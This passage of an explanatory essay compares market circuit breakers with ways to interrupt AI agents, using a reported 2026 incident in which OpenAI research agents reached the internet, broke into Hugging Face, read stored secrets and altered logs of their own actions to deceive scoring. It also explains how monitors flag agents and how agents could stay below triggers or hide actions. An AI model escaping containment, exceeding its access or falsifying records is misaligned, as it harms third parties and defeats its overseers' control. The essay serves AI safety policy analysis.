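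In September a research model gained limited internet access because of a configuration error, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. Accounts differ on when the pause began. Condon wrote that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed the incidents on government websites, on Friday 25 September. But Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying that work resumed 11 days after the pause began, which would mean it began on 20 September. The company may have stopped some work first and widened the pause later.

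During a trading halt, buyers can return without anyone repairing anything, so CME's five-second pause could help in 2010 before anyone knew what had gone wrong. A pause in training, however, does not change the AI agent. OpenAI took the damaged service offline on 5 July, fixed the faults it had found, and restarted its tests two days later, but agents reached the internet again on 8 July.

For this reason a fixed time limit makes little sense for AI agents. OpenAI said in September that it would resume only when it was confident it had more safeguards. It tested these by having agents try to escape, and fixed the weaknesses they found. Testing safeguards is a better basis for restarting than waiting a set number of days. But OpenAI was judging its own work, and its pause did not stop anyone else's training.

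The company also introduced a rule that resembles a circuit breaker. Its monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June the alarm was real, but staff let the test run because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause it if the system had classed the activity as serious enough.

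The rule is still slower than the safeguards in markets. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so the pause could come an hour after detection. If the agents' 17,000 logged actions at Hugging Face were spread evenly over three days, they carried out about 240 an hour. The rule also relies on staff to pause the activity, whereas a price band takes effect without anyone's approval.

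### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for ordinary controls

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor supported using circuit breakers on AI before the attack, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They argue that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires no drastic policy or technical breakthrough.

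Their argument starts from the many kinds of control that lie between a person approving every action and a system acting alone. Engineers in other fields have already developed several:

- Monitoring lets people intervene when a system behaves unexpectedly.
- Fail-safes put a malfunctioning system into a safe state.
- Circuit breakers stop it automatically, as they do in markets.
- Least privilege gives it only the access its task requires.
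- Reversible actions let people correct what it has done.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to adopt such controls largely out of self-interest, because an AI system that makes too many mistakes is bad for business. Regulation can add to that pressure, and they cite the response to the 2010 flash crash as an example. They also expect companies to introduce AI slowly where errors are dangerous, which would leave time to develop controls. They exclude military AI from their argument.

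The July attack challenges one premise of this argument, that the risks of AI come mainly from deployment and much less from development. The main model in the attack was a research prototype in an internal test. It could do harm without having any customers, so slow adoption by businesses gave nobody time to prepare.

But the attack also supports their view that the main defences should be outside the model. Hugging Face detected and stopped the agents without OpenAI's help and without knowing which model they used. OpenAI also reports that its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during the test when it ran them with the instructions and software of its public product. OpenAI ran this comparison on its own models after the attack. If the result holds up, ordinary safeguards that OpenAI had not used could have prevented much of the behaviour.

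In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan defended a broader idea, resilience, in a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They define resilience as a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Thompson thought AI was dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government measures, such as limits on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan answered that such limits depend on a single chokepoint. Nuclear controls work partly because enriched uranium is hard to get, but AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. They estimate that freely available models are only months behind the best ones.

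They would rather strengthen the systems that AI might be used to attack, for example by having experts use AI to find weaknesses in hospitals' and schools' computers before attackers do. They accept that this will not go smoothly by default, and recall that teenagers could take down major websites in the internet's early years. They think governments have neglected resilience because it requires many agencies and organisations to work together, while restricting AI companies takes only one decision.

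Hugging Face's quick repair is a good example of resilience, but it also shows a weakness in the argument for resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that resilience does not impose costs on AI companies. In July this meant that the victim had to clean up after another company's test, which creates the same moral hazard as cancelling trades. Legal liability would be one remedy, and Kapoor and Narayanan's first essay lists it among the ways to make companies pay for poor safety. Resilience also cannot make disclosed information secret again.

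### Six ways to interrupt an agent

Most detailed proposals for controlling agents apply within one company. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a control layer that checks an agent at seven points, from when it forms a plan to the final record. Besides allowing or refusing an action, the layer can at each point pause the agent, refer the decision to a person, reduce the agent's permissions, change the action, postpone it until a condition is met, or roll back an action the agent has already completed.

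Like Waghmare and Sufi's leak guard, the layer also tracks the agent's earlier actions, so it can block an email if the agent has already read a confidential file. Ordinary access checks evaluate each request separately and would allow both the file read and the email.

Permissions also shrink each time one agent delegates work to another, and no agent can do anything that those above it in the chain are not allowed to do. Suppose a manager can read customer files, pay refunds and send emails. She lets a planning agent read files and pay refunds, and the planning agent lets a second agent only read files. An attacker who takes over the second agent cannot use it to pay refunds, because the planning agent did not pass on that permission.

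Tallam, who works for an AI company, built the part of the system that makes these decisions and found that each took a few millionths of a second. That is fast enough to act before an agent's next step, but Tallam has not yet tested the full design with working agents. The design is also of little use if an agent can get around the control layer, so a stop control has to run where agents cannot change it. OpenAI's agents had gained administrator access to part of its systems by 19 July, and Axios reports that they could read 956 stored secrets there, including access details for the company's security monitoring.

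*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposes systems that many companies would share, both for linking an action to the agent and user behind it and for rolling back harmful actions. As with trade cancellation, other companies would have to agree in advance to reverse their side of a transaction. For instance, a shop could agree to void an agent's order within an hour, though this would not work for a meal that someone had already eaten.

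In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues consider markets in which AI agents trade with each other. They want designers to decide how closely these markets connect to the human economy, so that a failure among agents does not automatically spread. Price bands would fit these markets well. If agents bought computing time for $2 an hour and the price suddenly jumped to $20, a market operator could halt trading much as a share exchange does. But the halt would cover only trades on that market, and agents could also deal privately, which is how large nickel positions escaped the LME's notice.

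In AI research, "circuit breaker" is also the name of an unrelated training method that disrupts a model's internal processing when the model begins to produce harmful content, so that it does not complete the answer. This method does not halt a running system from outside.

### What number would play the part of price?

A share price combines the decisions of many buyers and sellers, and a 10 percent fall is unusual for any large company. Outside agent markets, no comparable single number shows that something has gone wrong with AI agents. An operator could instead track an agent's actions, spending, deleted records or attempts to reach new computers, and compare them with normal use.

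Such limits work for some failures. A coding agent that usually deletes fewer than ten database records a day could be limited to 50. That limit would have stopped the Replit deletion early, provided that the database enforced it. Spending limits work in a similar way. But an agent can do serious harm with one action, such as emailing a confidential file, and a limit on the number of emails wouldn't stop that.

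Counts are also misleading when many agents share the work. Hugging Face's 17,000 events, divided among 700 agents, come to about 24 per agent, so a limit of 50 actions per agent might not have stopped most of the agents. A joint limit of 1,000 actions would have stopped all of them in a little over four hours at the average rate, but the operator would first have had to know that the agents belonged together. Similarly, when a firm spreads its orders across ten US exchanges, each exchange can't see the firm's total activity.

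OpenAI monitors what agents do as well as how much they do. A quick automatic check of the model's internal activity flags suspicious cases, and slower, more thorough AI systems then examine the agent's actions and written reasoning for signs of theft, destruction or unauthorised access. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it monitors.

Dangerous actions are rare, so even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are dangerous. A check that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others produces about 1,000 false alarms a day. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would take 500 hours of staff time a day. The second stage of OpenAI's system is meant to remove most false alarms before they reach a person, but it may also dismiss a real alarm.

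Another advantage of a price band is that everyone can check it. Traders know the limit and can see when a share reaches it. An AI company chooses its own warning signs and can change them without telling anyone, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a system should have stopped.

### Who sees everything, and who can stop everyone?

A US listing exchange can pause trading in a share at every venue. In July, nobody had that kind of authority over the agents or could see everything they were doing. OpenAI could see the agents inside its own network, and Hugging Face could see what they did to its servers. The two companies were in contact on 17 July but did not realise they were looking at the same agents.

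OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection on 20 July by comparing evidence. OpenAI had found Hugging Face passwords in an account on a third company's service, and Hugging Face recognised both the passwords and the account. A shared system for reporting incidents might have revealed the connection earlier. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

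A regulator with the power to order a halt would have faced another problem, because on 16 July Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack. It could have been a commercial model, whose provider can cut off a customer, or an open-weight model on the attacker's own computers, which no provider could cut off. Identifiers for agents, like those Chan and colleagues propose, would help with companies that follow the rules, but less with agents that use stolen passwords, since those agents appear to be someone else.

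Having many operators also discourages voluntary pauses. If one company stops its agents and its rivals do not, that company loses time and customers, while the overall risk falls only a little. A market-wide halt avoids this problem because it binds every broker and exchange. Kapoor and Narayanan would reply that defences at the target work against everyone's agents, whether or not their operators cooperate. Hugging Face's experience supports this for break-ins, but a target can stop an attack only on its own systems, and the agents carried on inside OpenAI's network for six more days.

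### Agents that avoid the trigger

Unlike a falling share price, an AI agent that can find out how a limit works may change its behaviour to stay below it, or tamper with the records that would trigger it. Forlini reports that METR and Redwood found OpenAI's agents had made a large effort to alter the logs of their own actions. The agents did this to deceive the test's automatic scoring, but they could use the same skill to defeat a safety monitor.

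METR and Redwood later reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and reported on 22 October that agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

Engineers can respond with several independent controls, so that an agent has to defeat all of them at once. A limit on network access works even if an agent has falsified its logs, and the target's own records may contain evidence missing from the operator's. Asianet Newsable quotes OpenAI as saying that its autumn tests found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is some evidence that several layers help, but agents might still find a harder route, and the claim comes from the company that built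 the controls.

Training can make the problem worse. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded models for getting results by methods it had not intended, including breaking out of their tools. If a company's training encourages agents to get around obstacles, the company will have to keep strengthening any circuit breaker it relies on.

### What the law requires

An AI agent that trades securities for a firm in the European Union is subject to the kill-switch rule that has applied to algorithmic trading since 2018. For other uses, the clearest duty is in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024. The people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that halts it in a safe state.

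The words "safe state" matter because an abrupt stop can do harm. If an agent has cancelled a patient's old appointment but not yet booked the new one, halting it leaves her without an appointment.

This duty was due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force that July postponed it, as The National Law Review explains in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the duty would not have covered the research model behind most of the July attack.

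In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A narrower law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not require a shutdown control.
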